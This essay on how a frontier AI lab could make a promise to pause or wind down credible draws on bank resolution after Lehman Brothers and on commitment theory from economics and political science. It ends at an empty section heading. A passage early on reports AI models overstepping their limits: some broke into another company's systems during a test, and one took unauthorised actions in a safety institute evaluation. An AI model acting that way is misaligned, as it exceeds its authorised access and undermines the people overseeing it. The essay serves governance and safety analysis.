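# How an AI lab can make a promise to shut itself down credible in advance

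## What it means for an AI lab to stop, and why banks are the comparison

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many of their leaders and staff describe the technology as dangerous, and some labs have said they would halt their work if the danger became too great. Whether anyone should believe such a promise depends partly on whether the people making it are sincere, and partly on whether the company could stop with losses its managers would accept. Its ability to stop on those terms depends largely on what they arranged beforehand.

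In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." The sentence leaves open what evidence would change the company's mind, who would decide, and what exactly would stop. A month earlier, Anthropic had taken the danger seriously enough to warn prospective shareholders, in a legal document, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

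### Four kinds of stop

"Stopping" can refer to at least four different acts, which differ a good deal in their cost and in how much danger they remove.

| Act | What halts | What continues | How easily the lab can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing one training run | Work on a single new model | Research, other training, sales of existing models | Easily: staff and hardware are still in place |
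| Pausing all frontier development | Training of more capable models and the research behind them | Sales and upkeep of existing models, safety research | Easily at first, less so as staff leave and rivals pull ahead |
| Withdrawing a released model | Customers' use of that model | Training of its successors, sales of other models | Easily in technical terms, though lost customers may not return |
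| Winding down | Frontier work for good, or the whole company | Debts, legal duties, custody of the trained models | Hardly at all once staff and hardware have gone |

Press coverage of Amodei's essay shows how easily people confuse a delay in training with a pause in release. Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a delay in training that no particular incident had prompted. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general release. A lab that holds back a finished model can still use it internally, including to help build the next one, whereas a lab that delays pretraining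 does not yet have the model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei left open a longer delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

Delaying one training run by six weeks while research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), who gave the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought it slightly too low. The group also estimated the effect of Anthropic's experimental commitment to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own AI research. It expected the commitment to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. These are one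 group's modelled figures, with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that what a lab halts can matter more than how long the halt lasts.

Outsiders also have trouble telling a pause from an ordinary gap between training runs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the company would accept a stop that cost its owners money.

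Labs had paused some training earlier in the year, under more pressure. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks that followed two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had previously said that it would not need to pause if its safeguards held (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but said the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

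Neither company paused frontier development as a whole. A lab that did would keep selling its existing models but stop the training and research that lead to better ones. In June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a general slowdown if its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October share-listing document that it would not slow down alone. The November delay was a small exception.

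Competition explains the reluctance, because a lab that pauses for long enough while others carry on falls behind for good. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025), a playbook for an imaginary responsible lab, lists this as one of the lab's possible endings and calls it "self-destruction". A long pause by one lab alone therefore gradually becomes a wind-down of its frontier work, even if nobody planned it.

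Withdrawing a released model does much less to slow the frontier than holding back the next one. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, and they were still offline later that month. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) contrasts this with a pause that a lab governs itself, which applies to the next model and takes effect before release. A government order to withdraw a model is little evidence of whether the company would hold back its next one.

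### The parts of a lab

Each part of a lab can obstruct a stop, but trained models are unusual because they can still be used after the lab closes. A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. A lab that closes must therefore guard its weights, destroy them or hand them to someone else. It might be forced to hand them over. Nolan noted that Anthropic's listing document includes possible nationalisation among the company's political risks.

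Computing power is a lab's largest expense. Labs own some of it and rent a great deal, often under contracts that run for years. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and has about $131 billion on hand. A lab that stops work must keep paying unless its contracts let it out, and the terms vary. The investment site inter.capital describes one agreement with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can leave at 90 days' notice, and another that commits Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Competitors can also use any chips that a stopped lab gives up.

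The staff know how to build the next model and can take that knowledge to a rival within weeks, so a stop that keeps them together for safety work is very different from one that scatters them. They may also be the people pressing for a stop. Nolan reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading labs signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to help create a way of slowing frontier development.

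Customers have built products and working routines around the models, and their payments fund the rest of the lab's work. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic also relies on its own models to write a large and growing share of its code and to do more and more of its research, including safety research, so switching them off would hamper the people it needs to make the technology safe.

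Investors supply the money and, in most companies, choose the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board, while the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. This structure gives Anthropic more room to stop than an ordinary corporation has. But a share sale raised $81 billion before its stock market debut on 19 November, by Ortutay's account, and the new owners can sell their shares or sue. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has told them that it will lose to its rivals unless it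 uses AI to speed up its AI development.

### The problem of 2008

Governments faced a related problem with large banks in the 2008 financial crisis. A bank borrows much of its money for short periods, sometimes overnight, and lends it for long ones. Ordinary bankruptcy freezes most of what a firm owes while a court sorts out the claims, and most companies' creditors can wait. But when a large bank goes bankrupt, other banks, funds and businesses lose access to money they need the same day. They sell whatever they can, prices fall, other banks that hold similar assets begin to look weak, and lenders pull out of those banks too. The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 spread damage in this way. Governments' alternative was to rescue failing banks with public money.

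This choice undermined governments' threats long before any bank was in trouble. A finance minister could announce that the next large bank to fail would get no help, but lenders could see that carrying out the threat would hurt the whole economy and that the minister would probably bail the bank out. So they lent to the largest banks on easy terms, which encouraged those banks to take more risk and made a failure more likely.

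After the crisis, governments tried to make sure they could actually close a failing bank. In a process called resolution, a public authority closes or restructures the bank outside ordinary bankruptcy. It takes control, keeps essential services such as payments running, and puts the losses on shareholders and creditors before taxpayers.

A living will is a large bank's plan for its own orderly failure, which it submits to regulators. The bank explains which businesses it could sell or close and how the rest would keep running in the meantime. Regulators can then find obstacles and order changes while the bank is still healthy.

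A lab that says it would stop, but has prepared nothing, is in a position like the finance minister's. Suppose its researchers find convincing evidence that the next model would be uncontrollable. Stopping would mean defaulting on computing contracts, losing staff to competitors, cutting off customers and destroying most of the shareholders' money, with no settled plan for the weights. If the lab carried on, it would be taking the risk it had promised not to take. Its managers will look hard for reasons to doubt the evidence, and anyone who foresees this has reason to discount the promise now.

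The comparison has limits. A bank closes because it has run out of money or lost its lenders' trust, and a public authority can force it to close. A lab would have to stop while its business was thriving, based on its own judgement of a danger that others dispute, and it has no resolution authority to call on. A bank does the public most harm when it closes in a disorderly way, so delaying the closure with a rescue at least keeps things calm for a time, whereas a lab may do more harm by continuing than by stopping.

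Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also separate preparing to stop from stopping, but for the world as a whole. They call the legal, technical and institutional means of halting AI development the "Off Switch" and the decision to use them a "Halt", and they argue that even people who see no need for a halt today should want the means to exist. Their Off Switch would cover every developer at once, and a single lab needs a much smaller version of it.

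### The case for closing voluntarily

*A frontier AI company should shut down* (MichaelDickens, June 2026) proposes that any one of the leading companies close now and announce that nobody knows how to make its technology safe. The essay argues that governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that gave everything up for this reason. Other labs, some of which say they would slow down if their rivals did, would see that one company had gone first. MichaelDickens does not expect a single closure to produce good regulation or a coordinated slowdown, but considers it better than the present course of racing ahead while doing some safety research.

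The obvious drawback is losing that safety research, since the lab most likely to close is the one that cares most about it. MichaelDickens replied that the companies' research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, that much useful work does not need frontier models, and that a lab could arrange access to other companies' models for the rest. The lab could also spend its whole budget on safety and international coordination until the money ran out, which would amount to a pause in frontier development followed by a wind-down.

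Amodei takes the opposite view of what a careful lab achieves by staying. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Roger Dearnaley put this kind of reasoning into numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. If things have an 80% chance of going well when the careful lab stays in the race, and a 60% chance when it leaves the race to others, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

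The calculation changes if a closure might set off a general slowdown. If such a slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, closing beats continuing once the chance of setting it off exceeds about 57%. MichaelDickens expects a lower chance than that, and so must also reject the 80% figure to favor closing, as the essay's criticism of the labs' safety research implies. The dispute is therefore as much about how good the careful lab is as about how the world would react.

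Readers who replied to the essay were doubtful about the reaction too. Some predicted that the public would see a company making excuses to quit because it was losing the race, or losing money as a bubble burst. One imagined a rival's chief executive telling investors the next day that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had fled, but that his own firm knew how to handle it. Others thought that a closure would look like surrender after Anthropic's public quarrel with the US government over military uses of its models. These are guesses, and they apply most to a closure without warning. A company that had published its conditions years earlier, and stopped when they were met, would be harder to accuse of inventing a pretext.

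The essay also raises three questions for people who think a lab should stop later, under some circumstances, and the replies did not settle them: under what conditions should it stop, how would anyone recognise those conditions, and how would anyone know that the lab would follow through? Clymer partly answers the first. He argues that slowing down significantly probably does not help until AI has sped up AI software research about threefold, and that the timing after that is hard to specify. He offers little on follow-through, since he did not mean the plan to be enforceable. One reader of the essay suggested that a lab should put safeguards in place to keep closure possible before it sells shares to the public, which is close to what regulators have asked of large banks since 2008.

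## When a promise to stop can be believed

Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when other people expect its maker to keep it, because keeping it will be the maker's best choice when the time comes. Managers can sincerely promise to stop and still prefer to carry on two years later. Most of the theory concerns what people can do beforehand to change that later choice, and much of it grew out of the study of bargaining.

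### Gaining by giving up options

Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows this, he won't believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is his limit, and will wait for him to give in. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), describes a way to make the claim true. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. A seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

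The buyer has gained by giving up a choice. Schelling saw the same tactic in union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders would lose their own positions if they settled for less. He used the argument again in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he kept finding examples during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

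A lab that promises to stop wants rivals, governments and its own staff to rely on its word. Schelling treated promises of this kind separately from threats. Someone on the other side has to be able to enforce such a promise. He pointed out that companies benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company that no court could force to repay. A chief executive who writes in an essay that the company would stop gives readers no right to sue if it doesn't.

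Few real commitments are as firm as the buyer's bet. People can usually back down if they accept a loss, and later theorists studied how large that loss is. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) describes two people who each claim a share of a cake and can later retreat from the claim at a loss. A bargainer's share rises with the marginal cost of retreating, which is the extra loss from giving up a little more. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains that the tactic strengthens a bargainer's position only if the loss from backing down would be large enough. When both sides have made retreat very damaging to themselves and their claims conflict, a stalemate is likely.

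It also matters whether the other side knows how much the lab would lose by backing out. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 bargaining model, neither party knows how much the other would lose by backing down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that the parties can then fail to agree, and that if large losses are rare, every equilibrium of the model includes some chance of failure. A lab could face similar trouble if it really has bound itself to stop but its suppliers think it would lose little by backing out. They may refuse to discuss how their contracts would end, because they expect the lab to give way.

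### Time inconsistency

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but not the best one to follow later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But everyone can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best policy, so people build and the government puts up the levees. This happens even though nobody was deceived about the facts and the government's aims never changed.

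Patents raise the same difficulty. A government encourages invention by promising inventors a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, society would do better if anyone could copy it. Few people propose cancelling patents for that reason, because they can see that it would discourage future inventors.

Kydland and Prescott expressed the problem with two periods. Let S be the welfare of society, π₂ the government's policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second periods. A government that decides afresh in the second period takes x₁ as given, since it has already happened. A government that could bind itself in advance would also take account of this term:

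(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the brackets is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions, through their expectations. The part in brackets is the effect of those earlier decisions on welfare, both directly and through what people do next. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if one of these parts is zero. Neither is zero in the flood plain example, because people build there when they expect levees, and the government wanted to avoid that building.

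Kydland and Prescott showed that a central bank's freedom to choose its policy can itself do harm. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a central bank that can choose afresh each year is tempted to create surprise inflation. People foresee this and expect higher inflation from the start, and the country ends up with more inflation and just as much unemployment. Before this argument, as Fischer (1988) explained, the case for binding a central bank by rules looked weak, because a bank without rules could always choose whatever policy the rule would have prescribed.

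Bank bailouts fit the pattern closely. Lenders who count on a rescue are like people who build on a flood plain and count on a levee. *Time Consistency*, from the blog Money and Banking, lists prudential regulation, the rules that limit how much risk banks take, among its main examples of the problem.

A government's threat not to rescue a bank is believable if letting the bank fail would hurt the government less than rescuing it and breaking its word. Preparing for an orderly failure reduces the damage from letting the bank fail, and a law that obstructs bailouts makes a rescue harder. Market evidence is needed to judge whether lenders have found such measures convincing since 2008.

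A lab's promise to stop can weaken over time. The lab gets most of the promise's benefits before it has to stop, for example by attracting recruits who worry about safety or by winning some patience from regulators. Meanwhile, investors and suppliers who doubt the promise put in more money and build data centres for the lab, and customers arrange their work around its models. All of this makes stopping harder, so doubts about the promise make the lab less likely to keep it, even if its managers were sincere.

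### An invented example

A simple calculation combines these ideas. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. They represent the lab's own gains and losses, as its managers see them after a trigger (the finding or event that obliges the lab to stop) has occurred.

If the lab carries on, it suffers some harm that stopping would have avoided, h, and pays a penalty for breaking its promise, p. If it stops, it forgoes the gain from carrying on, g, and bears the extra cost of stopping in a disorderly way, d. It stops if

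h + p ≥ g + d

Take h = 30 and g = 50 throughout, and vary only what the lab can arrange beforehand.

| Preparation | Cost of carrying on (h + p) | Cost of stopping (g + d) | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 + 5 = 35 | 50 + 25 = 75 | Carries on |
| Cheaper stopping only | 30 + 5 = 35 | 50 + 5 = 55 | Carries on |
| Larger penalty only | 30 + 30 = 60 | 50 + 25 = 75 | Carries on |
| Both | 30 + 30 = 60 | 50 + 5 = 55 | Stops |

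The lab can make its promise more credible by reducing its losses from stopping or by adding a penalty for breaking the promise. Reducing the losses from stopping would not be enough here, because the lab would give up 50 even in a perfectly orderly stop, but lose only 35 by carrying on. A penalty alone would work, but it would have to reach 45. If the lab first reduces the loss from disorder to 5, a penalty of 25 is enough. Preparation therefore makes the promise easier to keep and lowers the penalty that the lab's owners have to accept in advance, which may decide whether they accept one at all.

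In the example, h is only the harm to the lab. If an uncontrollable model would do 1,000 units of damage to the world and 30 to its maker, a purely self-interested maker counts only the 30. Some managers clearly care about strangers and will count more. But outsiders cannot measure how much they care, and those managers may be replaced by people who care less, so it is safer to arrange penalties and contracts that would also work on an indifferent manager.

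Even with both levers in use, the margin in favour of stopping is only 5. If the managers talk themselves into believing that the harm would be 20 instead of 30, carrying on costs 50 and stopping costs 55, so they carry on. They also carry on if the model turns out to be worth 60 instead of 50. In a fast-growing company the gain from carrying on may rise every year, so the penalty will gradually stop working unless it grows with the business.

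Outsiders have to be able to see both the penalty for carrying on and the preparations for an orderly stop. Suppose the lab has arranged both but published only the penalty. A rival who knows that the penalty is 30, and assumes that a stop would be as chaotic as ever, compares 60 with 75 and concludes that the lab will carry on. The lab would in fact stop, but the rival will not plan for that or be influenced by it. Schelling made the general point that binding yourself only gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand the commitment. A lab can also make the opposite mistake of announcing a plan for an orderly stop that nobody has checked. If the real loss from disorder is still 25, people will rely on a promise that the lab will break.

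A lab could instead let someone else decide. Schelling described handing a threat over to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the other losses. Such an agent would give little weight to the lab's lost profit. The inequality then applies to the agent and to anyone who can dismiss the agent.

### Evidence that outsiders can use

James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways political leaders can convince other states that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, by ensuring that failing to follow through would hurt them later, for example by angering voters at home. Or they can sink costs, by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of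 war.

For a lab, tying hands means raising p. A sunk cost does not change the later choice. If a lab has spent 20 units on safety research and can never recover the money, every number in the table is still the same on the day it has to decide. Outsiders may learn something from the spending about what the managers value, but they should not treat it as a substitute for a penalty.

Many real actions combine Fearon's two pure cases. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, noted that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. Bluffing became possible again when he included both effects in one model. An expensive preparation is therefore weaker evidence of resolve than the pure cases suggest.

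Steps that make stopping cheaper fit neither of those cases. They better match what the political scientist Kai Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), called "reducible" costs, which someone pays in advance and can offset later by carrying out the threat or promise. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more convincing with the bags already packed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which did little to help win a war but reduced what the United States stood to lose in one. A lab takes a similar step when it pays in advance for secure storage of its model weights or negotiates its way out of long computing contracts.

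Quek tested the idea on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read about an imaginary country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each participant saw only one of four kinds of signalling cost, set at zero, low or high. Sunk costs, penalties for backing down and instalments due whatever happened made the threat more believable only when they were high. Reducible costs did so even when they were low.

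This is encouraging for a lab that wants to prepare in modest steps, but the evidence is indirect. The participants were members of the public judging a fictional government, not investors or rival executives judging a company. In the reducible version, the country also got its whole outlay back if it carried out the threat, which resembles a refundable deposit more than prepaid closing costs. A deposit the lab recovers by stopping affects its choice in the same way as a fine for carrying on, since only the difference between the two options matters. The experiment supports using deposits at least as much as it supports prepaying closing costs.

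A deposit is a modern form of hostage. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts how Greek city-states exchanged human hostages during the Peloponnesian Wars to support their peace agreements. In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) studied how hostages can support trade. He noted that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside investments that are specialised and hard to reverse. He distinguished commitments, which involve reciprocal acts that protect an exchange, from threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage.

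Two labs could each deposit a large sum with a third party, and either lab would lose its deposit if it kept training after both had agreed to stop. This would address part of the worry about stopping alone, since each lab would have a reason to expect the other to stop too. But the arrangement works only if the third party would really keep the money. If it would rather return the deposit and stay on good terms with the lab, the lab will know this, and the deposit won't deter it from training.

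### Binding against flexibility

Reiter argues that governments almost never tie their hands in matters of war, even though doing so works well in theory. Leaders prefer weaker promises because they fear that a strong one would commit them to fighting the wrong war. All the alliances signed since 1945 contain flexible language that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty, which is partly why he finds no clear violations. Even the Soviet system Perimeter, which popular accounts describe as a doomsday machine, did not give a computer the ability to start a nuclear war.

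Reiter does not extend the claim to every field. He expects people to bind themselves more readily where credibility matters more and inflexibility does less harm. It is unclear how well a lab's promise meets those conditions. A lab would give up some of its freedom to avoid a catastrophe, which is the same reason governments keep theirs. A mistaken stop could ruin the company, but it would not destroy a country. For society, then, the case for binding looks stronger than it does with alliances. The company's owners may disagree because they would bear most of the losses from a mistaken stop, so outsiders should expect them to want loopholes. Anthropic, for example, has already changed its pledge to pause.

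The owners' fear is reasonable, because a penalty also applies after a false alarm. Suppose the trigger occurs but the danger is not real, so that h is 0. With the cost of disorder at 5, the lab loses 55 by stopping. A penalty of 60 would make it stop needlessly, whereas with a penalty of 30 it would carry on and pay. With any penalty of at least 25 but less than 55, the lab stops if the harm is 30 and carries on if there is none, which is the desired result in both cases. Such a penalty works partly like an escape clause, a stated condition under which a promise no longer binds, because the lab can get out of the promise by paying a substantial sum.

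This arrangement relies on the lab to judge the danger honestly. Managers who want to carry on have a motive to decide that the alarm was false, and outsiders may see only a lab that broke its promise and paid the fine. Schelling noted that people who retreat from a commitment look for an excuse, preferably a new reading of what they promised. He advised tying threats to visible acts and clear limits, even somewhat arbitrary ones, to leave less room for excuses. But such limits also tend to produce false alarms. An escape clause requiring an independent judge to confirm the alarm would help with both problems, if the lab can find one whom outsiders trust and who can decide in time.

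Penalties can also be renegotiated. Schelling noted that in his own example of the house, the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Suppose an investor is entitled to the lab's penalty of 30. Before any penalty, carrying on is better for the lab than stopping by 25, so the lab would pay up to 25 to be released. The investor gets nothing if the lab stops, so it has reason to accept almost any offer. If they settle on 10, carrying on costs the lab 40 and stopping costs it 55, so the lab carries on. Both parties are better off, but the people the promise was meant to protect have no say.

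Schelling suggested making release from the promise harder by betting with many people at once, or with an institution whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A lab could also owe the penalty to someone who would lose more from the danger than the lab could offer for a release. Each of these arrangements strengthens the promise by making it harder to change, even when everyone has good reason to change it. In a survey of recent models, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen (2022) found that costly commitments whose success is uncertain can make wasteful outcomes unavoidable.

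A lab can reduce all these losses by promising only a short pause that it can easily reverse. It will readily keep such a promise, so keeping it proves little. If a pause forgoes a gain of 2 and causes disorder worth 1, a penalty of 5 for breaking the promise is enough to make the managers pause even when they see no danger. Anthropic's six-week delay, after which its shares rose, may have been such a pause.

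Small steps can still build trust. Schelling recommended breaking a large threat into a series of smaller ones, so that carrying out the early ones makes the rest more believable. A lab could do the same with pauses that become longer and more expensive as the warning signs grow more serious. But outsiders would learn only that the lab will accept losses as large as those it has already accepted, so even ten painless pauses would be very weak evidence that it would go through with a wind-down.

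Finally, preparing for a stop may encourage the lab to take risks that make one necessary, much as the prospect of levees encourages people to build on a flood plain. Suppose a project has a one-in-five chance of ending in a forced stop, and the resulting disorder would reduce the project's value by 25 for an unprepared lab but by only 5 for a prepared one. The expected loss is then 5 for the unprepared lab and 1 for the prepared lab, so a project otherwise worth 3 is attractive only to the prepared lab. The added risk-taking does little harm if the trigger catches every danger in time, but if it misses some, the public is exposed to more of them.

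Bank regulators try to limit this effect by making shareholders and creditors bear the losses when a bank fails. A lab could likewise use its preparations to protect staff, customers and the public while leaving its shareholders exposed to losses. Shareholders would then have a reason to be careful beforehand, but also a stronger reason to resist the stop when it came.

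## How unprepared shutdowns go wrong

No frontier lab has closed, so nobody can directly measure the harm a disorderly closure would do. Three events give some idea of where that harm would come from: the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008, the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026. Only Lehman shut down, and none of the three events was a lab's own decision to stop dangerous work.

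### Lehman Brothers, September 2008

The investment bank had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. In August 2008, as its losses mounted, a senior executive suggested hiring bankruptcy lawyers as a precaution. A colleague refused because he feared the news would leak and cause the failure they were preparing for. His fear was reasonable, but it is a reason to plan earlier. FDIC (2011), a study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US agency that closes failed banks, argued that officials should work on closure plans inside large firms all the time, so that their presence would not alarm anyone.

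Lehman hired bankruptcy lawyers on Wednesday 10 September, the day it announced further losses. The lawyers began drafting court papers on Thursday. That day JPMorgan, one of the banks that settled Lehman's trades, demanded another $5 billion in collateral, and managers told the board that Lehman's liquid funds, which they had announced as $42 billion the day before, would fall to $30 billion.

On Friday evening the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, called in the heads of twelve investment banks. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, told them that the government would not contribute any money to a rescue. *Excerpts from Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), from the bankruptcy court's examination of the collapse, quotes a regulator who thought most of the bankers had probably taken Paulson's statement for a negotiating position. The New York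 Fed's chief lawyer confirmed that its own public refusal was a tactic to make the banks pay. Officials had rescued another investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March, so the bankers had good reason to doubt them.

Over the weekend the banks agreed to provide at least $20 billion to help Barclays, a British bank, buy Lehman. But Barclays would have had to guarantee Lehman's trades. British rules required a shareholder vote for that, and the British regulator would not waive it. The deal collapsed on Sunday. Lehman's managers were still considering a plan to wind the firm down over six months with help from the central bank, but officials told Lehman's lawyers that the firm needed to file for bankruptcy by midnight. At about 10:30 that evening the board hired a restructuring adviser, Bryan Marsal, and at 1:30 on Monday morning Lehman filed.

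A company entering bankruptcy normally files requests, called first-day motions, for the court's permission to continue ordinary business, such as using its bank accounts and honouring its contracts with clearing houses. Fleming and Sarkar report in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that Lehman initially filed few of these motions and included almost nothing about its strategy in its statement to the court.

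Lehman's parent company collected the group's cash in New York and sent the London brokerage what it needed. When the parent failed, the brokerage had no funds, and British authorities put it into insolvency proceedings. Valukas found that New York Fed officials had not known how completely the brokerage depended on the parent.

Staff and computer systems caused similar trouble. The US brokerage employed much of the group's workforce, including people at foreign subsidiaries, and owned computer systems that the whole group used. Central bank loans kept it open for a few days, and on 22 September Barclays took over almost all of its assets and employees. This left the group's bankrupt companies without control of the people and systems they had relied on. A clearing organisation also reversed transfers of customers' accounts, so $468 million of customers' assets that should have been safe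 were seized. A court restored the transfers the following February.

Lehman's derivatives did the most damage to its finances. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and Lehman was party to more than 900,000 of them. Bankruptcy law usually stops people from ending their contracts with a bankrupt firm, but it exempts most derivatives. Lehman's parent company had guaranteed nearly all of its subsidiaries' derivatives, so its bankruptcy filing counted as a default on them even where the subsidiary had not yet gone bankrupt.

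Each trading partner could then choose whether to end its contracts with Lehman. Those that gained by ending them did so, and could claim the cost of replacing them, which they had considerable freedom to estimate. Many that would have owed Lehman money by ending them kept their contracts open and stopped making payments. By 13 November, 733,000 trades had ended. Sorting out the claims took years, and by September 2010 Lehman had reached final settlements on only 46% of its derivatives contracts.

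### What the disorder cost

The usual estimate, from an analysis by Marsal's firm, is that the abrupt filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value. Fleming and Sarkar repeat this estimate and add that Lehman lost $48 billion it could have collected on its derivatives in a calmer closure. The finance blog Naked Capitalism (2008) quotes Marsal's view that a few extra weeks would have been enough to transfer or unwind most of the trades.

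The blog's author doubted that, arguing that securities firms do not decay in an orderly way. Lehman's lenders were already leaving, and it is unclear who would have financed it for those weeks. Fleming and Sarkar also mention an alternative view, that Lehman ultimately lost little on its derivatives because its trading partners had overstated their claims and the court later overturned some of them. *The Indirect Costs of Lehman's Bankruptcy* (Denison, Fleming and Sarkar, 2019) points out that other firms may have gained some of what Lehman lost, in which case that part was not a loss to society. The $75 billion is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the loss to Lehman's creditors, made by an adviser who had taken over the bankrupt firm.

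The FDIC estimated what those creditors would have received if it had closed Lehman under powers that Congress gave it in 2010. The parent company's accounts showed $20 billion of shareholders' equity and $15 billion of low-ranking debt, which would have absorbed the first $35 billion of losses. The FDIC assumed losses of $40 billion. The remaining creditors would therefore have lost $5 billion of their roughly $175 billion in claims, recovering about 97 cents on the dollar.

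Liberty Street Economics' *Creditor Recovery in Lehman’s Bankruptcy* (2019) gives the amounts that creditors actually received.

| Group of creditors | Recovery per dollar owed |
|---|---|
| Parent company's general creditors, in the FDIC's imagined orderly closure | 97 cents |
| Parent company's senior unsecured creditors, as forecast in January 2011 | 21 cents |
| All outside creditors, as actually paid by 2019 | About 31 cents |
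| The same payments, discounted for years of delay | 21 to 26 cents |
| Customers of the US brokerage | 100 cents |

The FDIC's estimate of 97 cents on the dollar depends heavily on its assumptions. Potential buyers had questioned between $50 billion and $70 billion of Lehman's assets. If $70 billion had been worthless, the same calculation would have creditors recovering 80 cents. The FDIC also assumed that nobody would call on the parent's guarantees of its subsidiaries' debts, that Barclays would buy the business, and that the British authorities would approve. It was describing what it could have done with its own new powers, and critics have called several of its assumptions overoptimistic. The gap between 97 and 31 cents therefore probably exaggerates how much the disorderly bankruptcy cost creditors, though nobody has established the true figure.

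The recovery of customers' property is better evidence for preparation, because it happened. US law already had a separate procedure for failed brokerages that put returning customers' property first, and customers got back almost $190 billion. About half of the claims were resolved quickly because the customers' accounts could move to other brokers. The law did not achieve this alone, since the central bank also lent the brokerage between $20 billion and $28 billion a day from 15 to 17 September. Returning customers' own property in full is also easier than repaying lenders when a company has too few assets.

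### OpenAI, November 2023

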